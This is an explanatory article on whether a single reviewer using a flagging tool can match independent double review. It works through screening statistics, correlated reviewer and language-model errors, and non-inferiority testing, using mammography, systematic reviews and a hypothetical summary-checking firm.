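# Human review of automated outputs: can one reviewer with a flagging tool match two independent reviewers?

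## One reviewer with a flagging tool, or two independent reviewers

In double review, two people check the same item. Breast screening programmes in many European countries have two readers examine every mammogram. Teams compiling systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question, have two people decide which studies to include. This doubles the labour, most of which is spent on items with nothing wrong. Software that marks suspect items has raised the hope that one person using it could do as well as two people without it.

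Suppose a firm uses a language model to write 1,000 summaries of long documents, and 50 of the summaries contain a serious error, such as a wrong sum of money or a finding that is not in the source. Those 50 are the targets, the summaries a reviewer is meant to find. The firm can pay two people to check every summary against its source, or it can pay one person and buy a flagging tool, software that marks summaries or passages within them as likely to need attention and leaves the decision to the person.

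### What the second person adds

Suppose one reviewer reads all 1,000 summaries and catches 40 of the 50 errors. A second, equally skilled reviewer also reads them all and catches 40, including 34 that the first reviewer caught. Together they find 46 errors, so the second reviewer adds six. If both had missed the same ten errors, the second reviewer would have added none.

So the colleague has to judge the summaries, not the first reviewer's verdicts. In independent double review, two people judge every item without seeing each other's judgement, and a fixed rule combines the two. The rule may act on anything that either person marks, or send disagreements to arbitration, where a further judgement settles them. "Independent" describes only the procedure, not the reviewers' errors, because a summary that fools one careful reader will often fool another.

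Cochrane, the organisation that sets standards for systematic reviews in health care, requires two reviewers to decide independently which studies to include. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* says that this duplication reduces mistakes and keeps one person's biases from shaping the selection. A second reviewer is desirable but not compulsory for the first pass through titles and abstracts.

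A second reader catches more cancers but also calls back more women who don't have cancer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first readers called back 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see those decisions, called back another 612 women and found another 82 cancers. About 13% of the additional call-backs found a cancer, against 21% of the original ones, which is roughly what one would expect if the first readers had already caught the easy cases.

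*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with second readers who could not, across 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman at her first screen, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. This matters because these centres arbitrate disagreements, and a second reader who copies the first can keep a case from reaching arbitration. Of the women called back, 22.1% had cancer where the second reader was blinded and 20.6% where the second reader was not. That difference deserves less weight, because first readers also called back fewer women where the second reader was blinded. First readers had no earlier decision to see, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

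In England, second readers called back about 2.3% of the women whom the first reader had passed, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. But Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study, in a programme without arbitration, where blinded double reading found 83% of cancers and unblinded reading found 76%. That gap suggests that seeing a pass can make the second reader less careful. The same applies to flagging tools, because a tool that leaves an item unmarked has in effect shown the reviewer a pass.

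### Four places to put the tool

Studies of "AI-assisted review" cover at least four arrangements, which differ in when the person sees the flags and in who decides.

| Arrangement | What happens | Who decides | Does a person look at unflagged items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags after an unaided review | The person judges each item alone, then sees the flags and may revise | The person | Yes, before seeing any flags |
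| Flags from the start | The flags are on the screen while the person reads | The person | Yes, knowing that the tool has not flagged them |
| Triage | The tool's score sets how many people read the item: none, one or two | The tool for skipped items, people for the rest | Only if the lowest scores still get a reader |
| Tool with a vote | The tool and one person judge separately, and a further person settles disagreements | The combining rule and the arbiter | Yes, one person does |

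The literature uses "second reader" inconsistently. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates detection software for medical images, uses the term in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) for software whose output appears immediately after the clinician's own unaided reading. In "concurrent" reading, the output is available throughout. Other authors use "AI as second reader" for a tool that has a vote and replaces a person.

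A single product can also flag some cases before human review and others after it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a German system with a "safety net" that flags cases only after an unaided review. If the radiologist judges a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the region and prompts a second look. The same system tags other mammograms "normal" in the worklist before anyone opens them. Radiologists still read the tagged mammograms, but spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with neither a tag nor an alert. Tagged mammograms are presumably easier, so the tag may not have caused the faster reading, but reviewers can spend less time on a case without skipping it.

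Triage has the most variants. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, sorted 13 studies by how the software was used. In some triage schemes, the software clears the lowest-scoring mammograms with no human reading, and the share cleared or otherwise removed from human reading ranged from 20% to 70%. Some schemes also automatically recall the women with the highest scores. In the Swedish trial MASAI, every mammogram had a human reading, with two readers for the top score band and one for all other bands.

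The 1,000 summaries illustrate the difference between skipping items and giving them fewer readers. Suppose the tool flags 120 summaries, which contain 42 of the 50 errors. If nobody reads the other 880, the remaining eight errors reach customers however good the reviewer is. In the other three arrangements, somebody reads all 880 and might catch those errors.

A tool that votes as the second reviewer still provides an independent second reading, but the result depends on the arbiter who settles disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* is a retrospective study that replaced the second reader with software for 50,000 women at two British centres and had 22 readers arbitrate. The arbiters rejected many of the software's false alarms, but they also overruled it when it flagged some women whose cancers were found only later.

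Assisted single review, in the strict sense, means that one person judges the items with the help of a flagging tool and has the final say. The reviewer may see the flags from the start or only after an unaided review. Most of the studies examine the other two arrangements, so they provide only indirect evidence about this one. Only two of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues collected showed flags from the start and left every decision to the radiologist. One gave the flags to both readers in a double-reading programme, and the other compared single readers before and after they had the software. Neither compared one assisted reader with two unaided readers.

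### The basic measures, worked on 1,000 summaries

The single reviewer without a tool catches 40 of the 50 errors but also marks 95 summaries that are fine.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer marks it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Reviewer passes it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from this table.

- Sensitivity is the share of true targets that the reviewer finds: 40 ÷ 50 = 80%.
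- Specificity is the share of items without a target that the reviewer correctly passes: 855 ÷ 950 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of marked items that really contain a target: 40 ÷ 135 = 29.6%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of passed items that really are clean: 855 ÷ 865 = 98.8%.

The last figure sounds splendid until one remembers that 95% of the summaries were clean before anybody read them.

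Assigning each summary to the correct column requires a reference standard, which is the best available determination of which items truly contain a target. In cancer screening, this may be a biopsy or later follow-up. For summaries, it will usually be another human judgement, made with more time and perhaps by several people, and it will contain some mistakes. The FDA advises that the people who establish the reference standard should not be the people whose performance is being tested.

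The reference standard also has to cover the items that the reviewer passed. If the firm rechecks only the 135 marked summaries, it learns only the top row. It can calculate the positive predictive value but not sensitivity, because the ten missed errors remain hidden. Cancer screening has the same problem, because a missed cancer may surface years later, so researchers often report the cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 people screened. The equivalent for the summaries is 40 errors found per 1,000. When two arrangements judge the same items, the unknown total number of targets cancels out when their sensitivities are compared. Finding 46 errors instead of 40 is 15% more, whether the batch held 50 errors or 80. This ratio doesn't show how many errors both arrangements missed.

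### Why rare targets distort the picture

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can mislead when most summaries should pass. The reviewer's accuracy is (40 + 855) ÷ 1,000 = 89.5%, while someone who passes every summary unread scores 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95%. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* describes the same problem in document search, where normally over 99.9% of documents are irrelevant and a system can appear to do well by calling everything irrelevant.

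One fix is to use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The reviewer then scores 85% and the person who reads nothing scores 50%. This is better, but it implicitly sets how much a missed error counts relative to a false alarm. With 50 bad summaries and 950 good ones, one missed error lowers the score as much as 19 false alarms. A firm might find that ratio about right or far too low, depending on what the error does to the customer.

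Rarity also drags down positive predictive value, even when the reviewer's skill stays the same. Write *p* for the share of items that contain a target. Then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 5% this is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), the 29.6% from before. If the language model improves until only 0.5% of summaries contain a serious error, the same reviewer's figure falls to 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.0995), or 3.9%, so about 25 in every 26 marks are false alarms. On a test set where half the summaries contain a serious error, the figure would be 89%. The same arithmetic applies to flags, so a tool that looked precise in a demonstration can produce mostly false alarms at work. FDA adds that an enriched test set may also shift sensitivity and specificity, because readers change how they read when they realise that targets are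 common.

Positive predictive values are also low in real studies. In the 2008 English trial of this question in mammography, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, single readers using computer-aided detection had a specificity of 96.9% but a positive predictive value of only 18.0%. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, had three small language models screen the records of three finished reviews. The original reviewers had kept between 0.1% and 1.0% of the records after reading full texts. Judged against those final decisions, at least one model found every eligible study in each review, but positive predictive value never exceeded 11%.

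### Two meanings of "recall"

In document retrieval, "recall" means sensitivity, and "precision" means positive predictive value. In screening, recalling a patient means calling her back for further tests, and the recall rate is the share of all people screened who are called back, whether or not they have the disease. In the table above, recall in the retrieval sense is 40 ÷ 50 = 80%, while the counterpart of the recall rate is 135 ÷ 1,000 = 13.5%. The aim is high sensitivity with a low recall rate. From here on, "sensitivity" means the share of targets found, for both documents and mammograms, and "recall rate" refers only to calling people back.

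### Equal in what respect?

Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) asked in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* whether one radiologist with the software is "at least as accurate as double reading". This wording leaves much undefined.

The comparison needs to include false alarms as well as sensitivity, because a reviewer who marks all 1,000 summaries has a sensitivity of 100%. The benchmark also depends on how double review handles disagreements. Suppose that each of the two independent reviewers wrongly marks 95 good summaries, 25 of them the same ones. Acting on every mark from either reviewer catches 46 errors and raises 165 false alarms. Sending disagreements to an arbiter adds 152 judgements, 12 of them on real errors. If the arbiter wrongly dismisses three of the 12, double review finds 43 errors and raises far fewer false alarms. An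 assisted reviewer who finds 44 errors therefore finds more than double review with an arbiter, but fewer than double review without one.

Reviewers' workload also has to be weighed against cancers found and patients recalled. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed one tool in 17 workflows at a Scottish screening service. One simulated workflow cut human workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine double reading had found; a more cautious one cut it by 37% and missed none. In a live workflow, people reviewed the tool's flags after routine double reading. This found 11 cancers beyond the 106 found routinely, but raised the recall rate by 11.3% and the workload by 6%. The software was the same throughout, so a claim that a tool "matches two readers" means little unless it specifies the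 workflow.

Two arrangements can each find 46 errors and miss a different four. A comparison of totals does not show these discordant targets, which are found under one arrangement and missed under the other. They can differ in importance, as a wrong drug dose and a wrong date do. Which targets are missed matters even more in screening. Cooper and colleagues cite an analysis of the English programme in which the cancers that only the second reader detected were smaller and of lower grade. Some of those cancers may never have harmed the patient, so an arrangement that misses them is not obviously worse.

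A study can therefore test whether one assisted reviewer's sensitivity is at most a stated amount below that of independent double review, on the same kind of items and against the same reference standard. It can also measure how many false alarms each arrangement produces and how many hours of human work it takes. The people who bear the consequences of missed errors should set the allowed difference in sensitivity, called the non-inferiority margin, before anyone sees the results. In a batch with 50 errors, a margin of five percentage points would let the assisted reviewer miss at most two more than the pair.

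## The probability of missing a target under each arrangement

The two independent reviewers in the example found 46 of the 50 errors. The first missed ten, and the second caught six of those. If their misses had been unrelated, the expected total would have been 48, because a second reviewer who catches 80% of all errors would have caught eight of the ten. That difference of two errors is the most the five-point margin allows, so the comparison depends heavily on how often both reviewers miss the same errors.

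### Two reviewers and a combining rule

Write *s* for the sensitivity of one reviewer working alone, so that the reviewer misses a given target with probability 1 − *s*. Suppose that two reviewers are equally skilled and that their misses are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. Both then miss the target with probability (1 − *s*)². If the firm acts on anything that either of them marks, the pair's sensitivity is

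1 − (1 − *s*)²,

which comes to 96% when *s* is 80%. The price is more false alarms. A clean item now passes only if both reviewers pass it, so if each has specificity *c*, the pair has specificity *c*². Two reviewers at 90% give 81%, or about 180 false alarms on the 950 good summaries. The pair in the example raised only 165, because some of their false alarms coincided. Shared mistakes reduce the cost of the second reviewer as well as the benefit.

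By contrast, acting only when both reviewers mark an item produces few false alarms but many missed targets. Arbitration falls between the two on both measures. Let *r* be the chance that the arbiter upholds a disputed mark on a real target, and *q* the chance that the arbiter dismisses a disputed false alarm. The percentages below assume independent errors, with *s* = 80%, *c* = 90%, *r* = 75% and *q* = 80%.

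| Rule | Sensitivity | Here | Specificity | Here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either marks | 1 − (1 − *s*)² | 96% | *c*² | 81% |
| Act only if both mark | *s*² | 64% | 1 − (1 − *c*)² | 99% |
| Arbitrate disagreements | *s*² + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*r* | 88% | *c*² + 2*c*(1 − *c*)*q* | 95.4% |

If *r* is one half, the arbitration formula gives exactly *s*, so a pair whose arbiter upholds half of the disputed true marks finds only as many targets as one reviewer alone. With a stricter arbiter, the pair finds fewer. This holds for any two equally sensitive reviewers, whether or not their misses are independent. In the firm's case, both reviewers found 34 errors and only one reviewer found each of another 12, so upholding half of the 12 gives a total of 40, the same as a single reviewer.

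An arbiter cannot recover a target that both reviewers missed, because there is no disagreement to settle. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026), two language models screened abstracts for a review of research on student comments about teaching. Neither model had access to the other's answers, and a person settled their disagreements. The person also handled some doubtful records, and dropped 223 of the 303 records with abstracts in that queue. Eligible studies that both models rejected would not have reached the person as disagreements.

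The choice of rule also matters when one machine checks another. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, paired language models to screen abstracts for two mental-health reviews. They tried including a record if either model selected it, including it only if both did, and letting the second model veto the first model's inclusions. A veto can remove false alarms but cannot recover a study that the first model missed. Pairing improved the models' overall discrimination, but sensitivity rose only modestly. The second model was also given the first one's decision and stated confidence, so the two reviews were not independent.

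### One reviewer and a flagging tool

Now replace the second reviewer with a flagging tool. Suppose that the person judges every item unaided, then looks at the flags, and never withdraws a mark because the tool stayed silent. A target that the person missed can still come to light, but only if the tool flags it and the person then accepts the flag. Let *f* be the chance that the tool flags a target the person missed, and *a* the chance that the person accepts such a flag. The sensitivity of assisted single review is

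*S* = *s* + (1 − *s*) · *f* · *a*.

If the firm's reviewer misses ten errors, the tool flags five of them and the reviewer accepts four of those flags, then *f* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, so the reviewer and tool together find 44 errors.

To match double review with sensitivity *D*, the assisted reviewer needs

*f* · *a* = (*D* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*).

The right-hand side is the share of one reviewer's misses that double review recovers. For the firm, it is 0.6 when either reviewer can raise an item, but only 0.3 with the arbiter whose decisions reduce the total to 43. If the two reviewers' misses are independent and either reviewer can raise an item, it equals *s*. To match double review in that case, the tool and the person's response to it must together recover misses as reliably as a fresh reviewer finds targets.

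The break-even value is higher for document screening than for the firm. In a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, summarised in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, one reviewer found 86.6% of the relevant studies and two found 97.5%. Rounding the second figure down to 97% gives a break-even value of 0.104 ÷ 0.134, or about 0.78. The tool would have to flag roughly nine in ten of the studies that the person missed, and the person would have to accept nearly nine in ten of those flags. Using the unrounded 97.5% raises the value to 0.81, because half a percentage point is a sizeable fraction of the few studies the person misses. The trial doesn't fix the value very precisely either, since combining the extremes of its two confidence intervals gives anything from about 0.44 to 0.94.

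All this assumes that the reviewer works as carefully with the tool as without it. If the prospect of flags makes the reviewer less careful and *s* falls from 0.866 to 0.80, the break-even value for a 97% benchmark rises from 0.78 to 0.17 ÷ 0.20 = 0.85. The tool may be unable to reach that value, depending on where the extra misses occur. If the reviewer is equally less careful on all items, many of the extra misses will be easy targets that the tool flags, and *f* will rise. If the reviewer is less careful only on items without a flag, the tool can recover none of the extra misses. Flags could then add at most the original 13.4 points, so *S* could not exceed 0.934.

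### The tool's advertised sensitivity is not *f*

*f* refers only to the targets that this reviewer missed. It can differ greatly from the figure that vendors normally quote, which is the share of all targets that the tool flags.

The tool that flags 42 of the firm's 50 errors has a sensitivity of 84%, but that figure alone doesn't determine whether the assisted reviewer will find more errors than the unaided pair. If the eight errors the tool misses are all among the ten that the reviewer missed, it flags only two of those ten and *f* is 0.2. If the reviewer caught all eight, the tool flags all ten and *f* is 1. A reviewer who accepts every correct flag would reach a total of 42 errors in the first case and 50 in the second, compared with 46 for the unaided pair.

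A reviewer can raise the acceptance rate *a* to 1 by accepting every flag, but this also adds false alarms. The firm's tool flags 120 summaries, of which 78 are fine. If the tool is as likely to flag a good summary that the reviewer passed as one that the reviewer wrongly marked, the reviewer had correctly passed about 70 of the 78. A reviewer who wrongly accepts one in ten of those 70 flags adds seven false alarms to the original 95. One who accepts them all adds 70, for a total of 165, the same number as the two unaided reviewers. A study that reports *a* should therefore also report how often people accept false flags.

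### Why two reviewers miss the same target

Some errors are harder to spot than others. Almost anyone would notice a summary of the wrong document, while a figure taken from the wrong row of a table gets past many readers. Let θ be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular target, and let it vary from target to target. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that target with probability θ². Over all targets, the average chance of a joint miss is

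mean of θ² = (mean θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the probability that both reviewers miss a target if their misses are independent. The variance is never negative, so the independence formula underestimates the probability that both miss unless every target is equally hard.

Two screening reviewers who each miss 13.4% of relevant studies will both miss 1.8% of them (0.134²) if they work independently and every study is equally hard. If instead half of the studies are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each reviewer misses 26.8% of the rest, each still misses 13.4% overall, but both miss 3.6% (half of 0.268²). The pair's sensitivity falls from 98.2% to 96.4%, even though each reviewer misses as many studies as before and still works without seeing the other's decisions. The 97.5% in the trial lies between these two figures, and its confidence interval, 95.1% to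 98.8%, includes both.

The firm's numbers fit the same pattern. If 25 of the 50 errors are obvious and a reviewer misses each of the other 25 with probability 0.4, each reviewer misses ten on average, and both miss the same four. One reviewer with a flagging tool can also match the pair more easily when both reviewers find the same items hard. In the screening example, the second reviewer catches 87% of the studies the first one missed when all studies are equally hard but only 73% when half are hard, so the break-even value of *f* · *a* is lower.

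This mathematics comes from software engineering. In the 1980s engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that a fault in one would rarely coincide with a fault in another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled the teams as random draws from a population of programmers and let the chance of failure vary between inputs. They proved that versions fail independently only if that chance is the same for essentially all inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five possible inputs, in which a single program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but in the model they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

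In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Majority votes among three versions were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions, but some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions. If reviewers behave similarly, adding a second one should help on average, but a particular pair could still do worse than one very good reviewer.

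Two reviewers may find different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams build by different methods. Each method has its own θ for each input, and the chance of a joint failure is the product of the two average θs plus the covariance between the θs. The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative when the hard cases for one tend to be easy for the other, which would make a joint failure less likely than if the versions failed independently.

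Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the argument about writing programs to searching one program for faults, which is much closer to reviewing. Repeating the same search procedure never makes the probability of missing a fault lower than it would be if the searches were independent, but combining two different procedures can, if each tends to find what the other misses. They considered this negative covariance more plausible for fault-finding than for writing programs, where they thought it unlikely in practice.

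The same algebra connects *f* to the advertised figure:

*f* = tool's overall sensitivity − covariance ÷ (1 − *s*),

where the covariance is between the person's and the tool's chances of missing each target. The person's misses are few, so 1 − *s* is small and even a slight covariance does a lot of damage. With *s* at 0.866, a covariance of 0.02 lowers *f* by 0.15.

### When flags change the reader's own judgement

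*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this kind of modelling to a radiologist using computer-aided detection. Its first model splits reading a mammogram into detecting a suspicious feature and deciding whether it probably indicates cancer. Either the radiologist or the tool can detect the feature, but only the radiologist decides. The pair misses a cancer if neither detects the feature, or if the radiologist sees it but judges it harmless.

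The value of *a* therefore depends on why the reader missed the error. A flag helps if the reader overlooked it, but much less if they saw it and dismissed it, because they may well make the same decision again. A second human reader repeats both the search and the judgement. If six of the firm's ten missed errors were oversights and four were misjudgements, a perfect tool might still recover only about six, while a second reader could catch any of the ten.

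Strigini and his co-authors doubted that the first model described real reading. Radiologists may not notice and decide in separate steps, they may treat a flagged feature differently from one they found themselves, and the tool's presence may change how well they do either. Their second model therefore makes no assumption about how the flags affect the reader. It needs only the chance *k* that the tool fails to flag a cancer, the reader's chance *u* of missing a cancer that the tool has flagged, and the chance *v* of missing one that it hasn't:

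chance of a miss = *u* + *k* · (*v* − *u*).

In the formula for *S*, flags could only add to the targets the reader finds. Here they can also lead the reader to miss targets, because *v* may be higher than the reader's miss rate without any tool.

The worked example uses invented but realistic values. Nine in ten cancers are easy, and the rest are difficult. The reader misses 14% of the easy cancers that the tool flags and 18% of those it doesn't. For difficult cancers, these figures are 40% and 90%. The tool fails to flag 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones.

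| Tool | Share of all cancers that the reader misses |
|---|---|
| As it stands | 18.9% |
| Ten times fewer failures on easy cancers | 18.7% |
| Ten times fewer failures on difficult cancers | 17.1% |
| No failures at all | 16.6% |

The last row follows from the same inputs. Even if the tool flagged every cancer, the reader would still miss one in six, because *u* remains. Only a change in how the reader responds to correct flags could lower *u*. In double review, acting on either reader's mark can catch a cancer that the other reader examined and wrongly dismissed. Most of the tool's potential benefit comes from the difficult cancers, although they make up a tenth of the total.

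The miss rate also depends on the case mix. When difficult cancers make up 20% of a trial set, the same reader and tool miss 23.5%, so a trial result needs reweighting before anyone applies it to ordinary work.

Strigini and colleagues warn against taking *v* − *u* as a measure of how much the tool helps. Readers could do worse on unflagged cancers because they rely on the flags, or because the cancers the tool fails to flag are the faint ones that readers miss anyway. Separating these explanations requires readings of the same cases with and without the tool. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed such data from 50 readers and 180 mammograms because standard assessments can fail to detect decisions that a tool makes worse.

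### Does a machine err differently enough?

People sometimes prefer a machine to a second person because they expect it to make different mistakes, which in principle can matter a great deal. The firm's second reviewer catches six of the first one's ten misses. A tool whose misses were independent of the first reviewer's would flag six of those ten if it found only 60% of all errors. If the reviewer accepted those flags, the tool would recover as many misses as a colleague who finds 80% of all errors.

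But a tool that found only 40% of errors, again independently, would flag four of the ten, fewer than the colleague would find. *Modelling software design diversity* makes the general point that combining two very different methods can work less well than using the better one twice, if the other is weak enough.

Machines seem to use different evidence from radiologists. ecancer, a cancer news service, reported a comparison in which radiologists looking for soft-tissue lesions relied mainly on brightness and shape. The neural networks used tiny details scattered across the image, mostly outside the regions that radiologists considered most important. It is therefore plausible that machines and radiologists miss different cancers, but the comparison doesn't show how often, since a cancer can be faint in both respects. The 11 extra cancers that the tool helped find in the Scottish screening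 service are more direct evidence. They show that *f* · *a* was above zero even for cancers that two readers had missed, but its value can't be calculated because nobody knows how many cancers the readers and the tool all missed.

However, a machine can learn people's blind spots from its training data. If the labels come from readers' decisions, the targets that readers usually miss are labeled clean, and the tool learns to pass them. Labels from biopsies and later diagnoses avoid part of this problem, but a tool that checks summaries will seldom have comparable labels.

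Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. The overlap was greater between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. This is a serious problem if one language model checks summaries written by another, because a checker that misreads the source in the same way won't flag the error. However, the measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models miss the same target.

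*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that higher accuracy does not necessarily make the errors of language-model judges more independent. If eight of ten judges prefer the same answer but three of the eight tend to make the same mistakes, the vote is weaker evidence than eight independent judgments would be. Switching to another type of model may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge, scored work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing items from one kind of judge to the other helped little. Some of that overlap may come from the reference standard, since human raters disagreed on some items and a doubtful label can make two sound judges both appear wrong. The data could not separate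 this from the effects of shared training or a shared tendency to read the rubric too literally.

These results are a good reason not to count two language models as two independent reviewers, but they are much weaker evidence about a language model paired with a person. Two models may miss the same errors and still both catch the ones that a tired human reader skips. In that case, *f* would be high even though the models' errors were closely correlated.

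The firm can only find out by measuring *f* directly. It would have a person review a batch unaided, run the tool on the same batch, establish the truth for every item, and calculate *f* as the share of the person's misses that the tool flagged. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 86.6% misses only about 13 targets in 100, and if 5% of items contain a target, the firm would need to check about 2,000 items to find 100 targets. If the tool flags ten of the 13 misses, the estimate of *f* is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.95, which is too wide to tell whether the tool reaches a threshold of 0.78.

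## How a claim of equal performance is tested

The firm can also compare the two arrangements directly, without using *f* and *a*, by running both on the same summaries and counting the errors each finds. Suppose it does this with 8,000 summaries, of which 400 contain a serious error.

| | Assisted single review finds it | Assisted single review misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double review finds it | 340 | 30 | 370 |
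| Double review misses it | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 358 | 42 | 400 |

Double review has a sensitivity of 370 ÷ 400 = 92.5%. Assisted single review has a sensitivity of 358 ÷ 400 = 89.5%, three percentage points lower. Another 8,000 summaries would give slightly different figures, so the firm needs to know how large the true loss in sensitivity could be.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

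The standard test for paired results is McNemar's test. It depends only on the discordant targets, which here are the 30 errors that only double review found and the 18 that only the assisted reviewer found. If the arrangements were equally sensitive, these 48 errors would split about evenly, as coin tosses do. The test statistic is

(30 − 18)² ÷ (30 + 18) = 3.0,

which gives a p-value of about 0.08. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so by the usual 5% convention the difference is not statistically significant.

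It would be a mistake to conclude that one person with the tool does as well as two. Write *b* and *c* for the two discordant counts and *n* for the number of true errors. The standard error of the difference is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*] ÷ *n* = 1.7 points,

and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −6.4 to +0.4 points. The assisted reviewer may be marginally better than the pair, or may miss six more errors in every hundred. As *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains, a non-significant result is an absence of evidence for a difference, which is not evidence that no difference exists. Too few subjects or too much variation can hide a real one.

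Small studies are the most likely to find "no significant difference". Azavedo and colleagues describe a British study of 6,111 mammography examinations in which double reading found 98.4% of the detected cancers and single reading with computer-aided detection found 91.5%, yet the difference was not significant. In the larger English trial of 2008, the two sensitivities differed by only half a point, but the confidence interval still extended about seven points either way. Azavedo and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient, though their reasons were the trial's incomplete follow-up, its very experienced readers and the lack of a second adequate study.

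### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

To support a claim of equal performance, a study has to rule out a loss that would matter. Here, Δ is the non-inferiority margin, and every difference is the assisted reviewer's sensitivity minus the pair's.

| Claim about assisted single review | Where the whole confidence interval must lie | The firm's result, with Δ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Superior: it finds more | Above 0 | Not shown |
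| Non-inferior: it is not worse by as much as Δ | Above −Δ | Not shown, because −6.4 is below −5 |
| Equivalent: it is neither worse nor better by as much as Δ | Between −Δ and +Δ | Not shown, for the same reason |

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), written for drug trials, calls for a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which limits the risk of a false claim to 2.5%.

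Researchers usually test equivalence with two one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. One checks whether the data rule out a loss of Δ or more, the other whether they rule out a gain of Δ or more, and both must succeed. The firm's data easily rule out a gain of five points (p below 0.001) but not a loss of five (p about 0.12). A firm that would welcome a better reviewer doesn't need to rule out a gain, so non-inferiority is normally the relevant claim.

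A method can be significantly worse than another and still count as non-inferior. If the firm had tested four times as many summaries and found the same proportions, the difference would still be −3.0 points, but the interval would run from −4.7 to −1.3. Double review would then be significantly better, but by less than the margin the firm had set.

The result can also depend on the confidence level. Many researchers run each one-sided test at 5%, which corresponds to a two-sided 90% interval. For the firm, that interval is −5.8 to −0.2, so with a six-point margin the assisted reviewer would pass under this convention but fail under the agency's.

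### Choosing the margin

A margin is the amount of extra harm considered tolerable, so it helps to state it as a number of missed targets. If eight women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, a five-percentage-point margin on sensitivity allows up to 40 more missed cancers per 100,000 women screened.

The margin should also be smaller than the second reviewer's contribution. Suppose one unaided reviewer finds 80% of errors and the pair finds 92.5%. With a margin of 12.5 points, a reviewer whose tool does nothing could qualify as non-inferior to the pair. A five-point margin preserves at least 60% of the second reviewer's contribution. The European Medicines Agency treats comparisons with an established drug in much the same way. The largest possible margin is the drug's advantage over placebo in past trials, taken at the lower end of its confidence interval, and the agency normally expects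 a smaller one. It does not consider preserving a fraction of the benefit sufficient justification for a margin, because losing the rest may still be serious.

Two of the agency's other warnings apply to the firm. Researchers shouldn't choose a margin because it is the one they have the resources to test, or widen it because they expect the new treatment to have other advantages. For assisted single review, the main advantage would be the saving in labour, which should be weighed later, in deciding whether a measured loss is worth accepting.

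A paper may give little justification for its margin. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* used a margin of ten points to compare two ways of reading breast images, because a larger fall in sensitivity "was considered unacceptable". This restates what a margin is without explaining why a fall of nine points would be acceptable.

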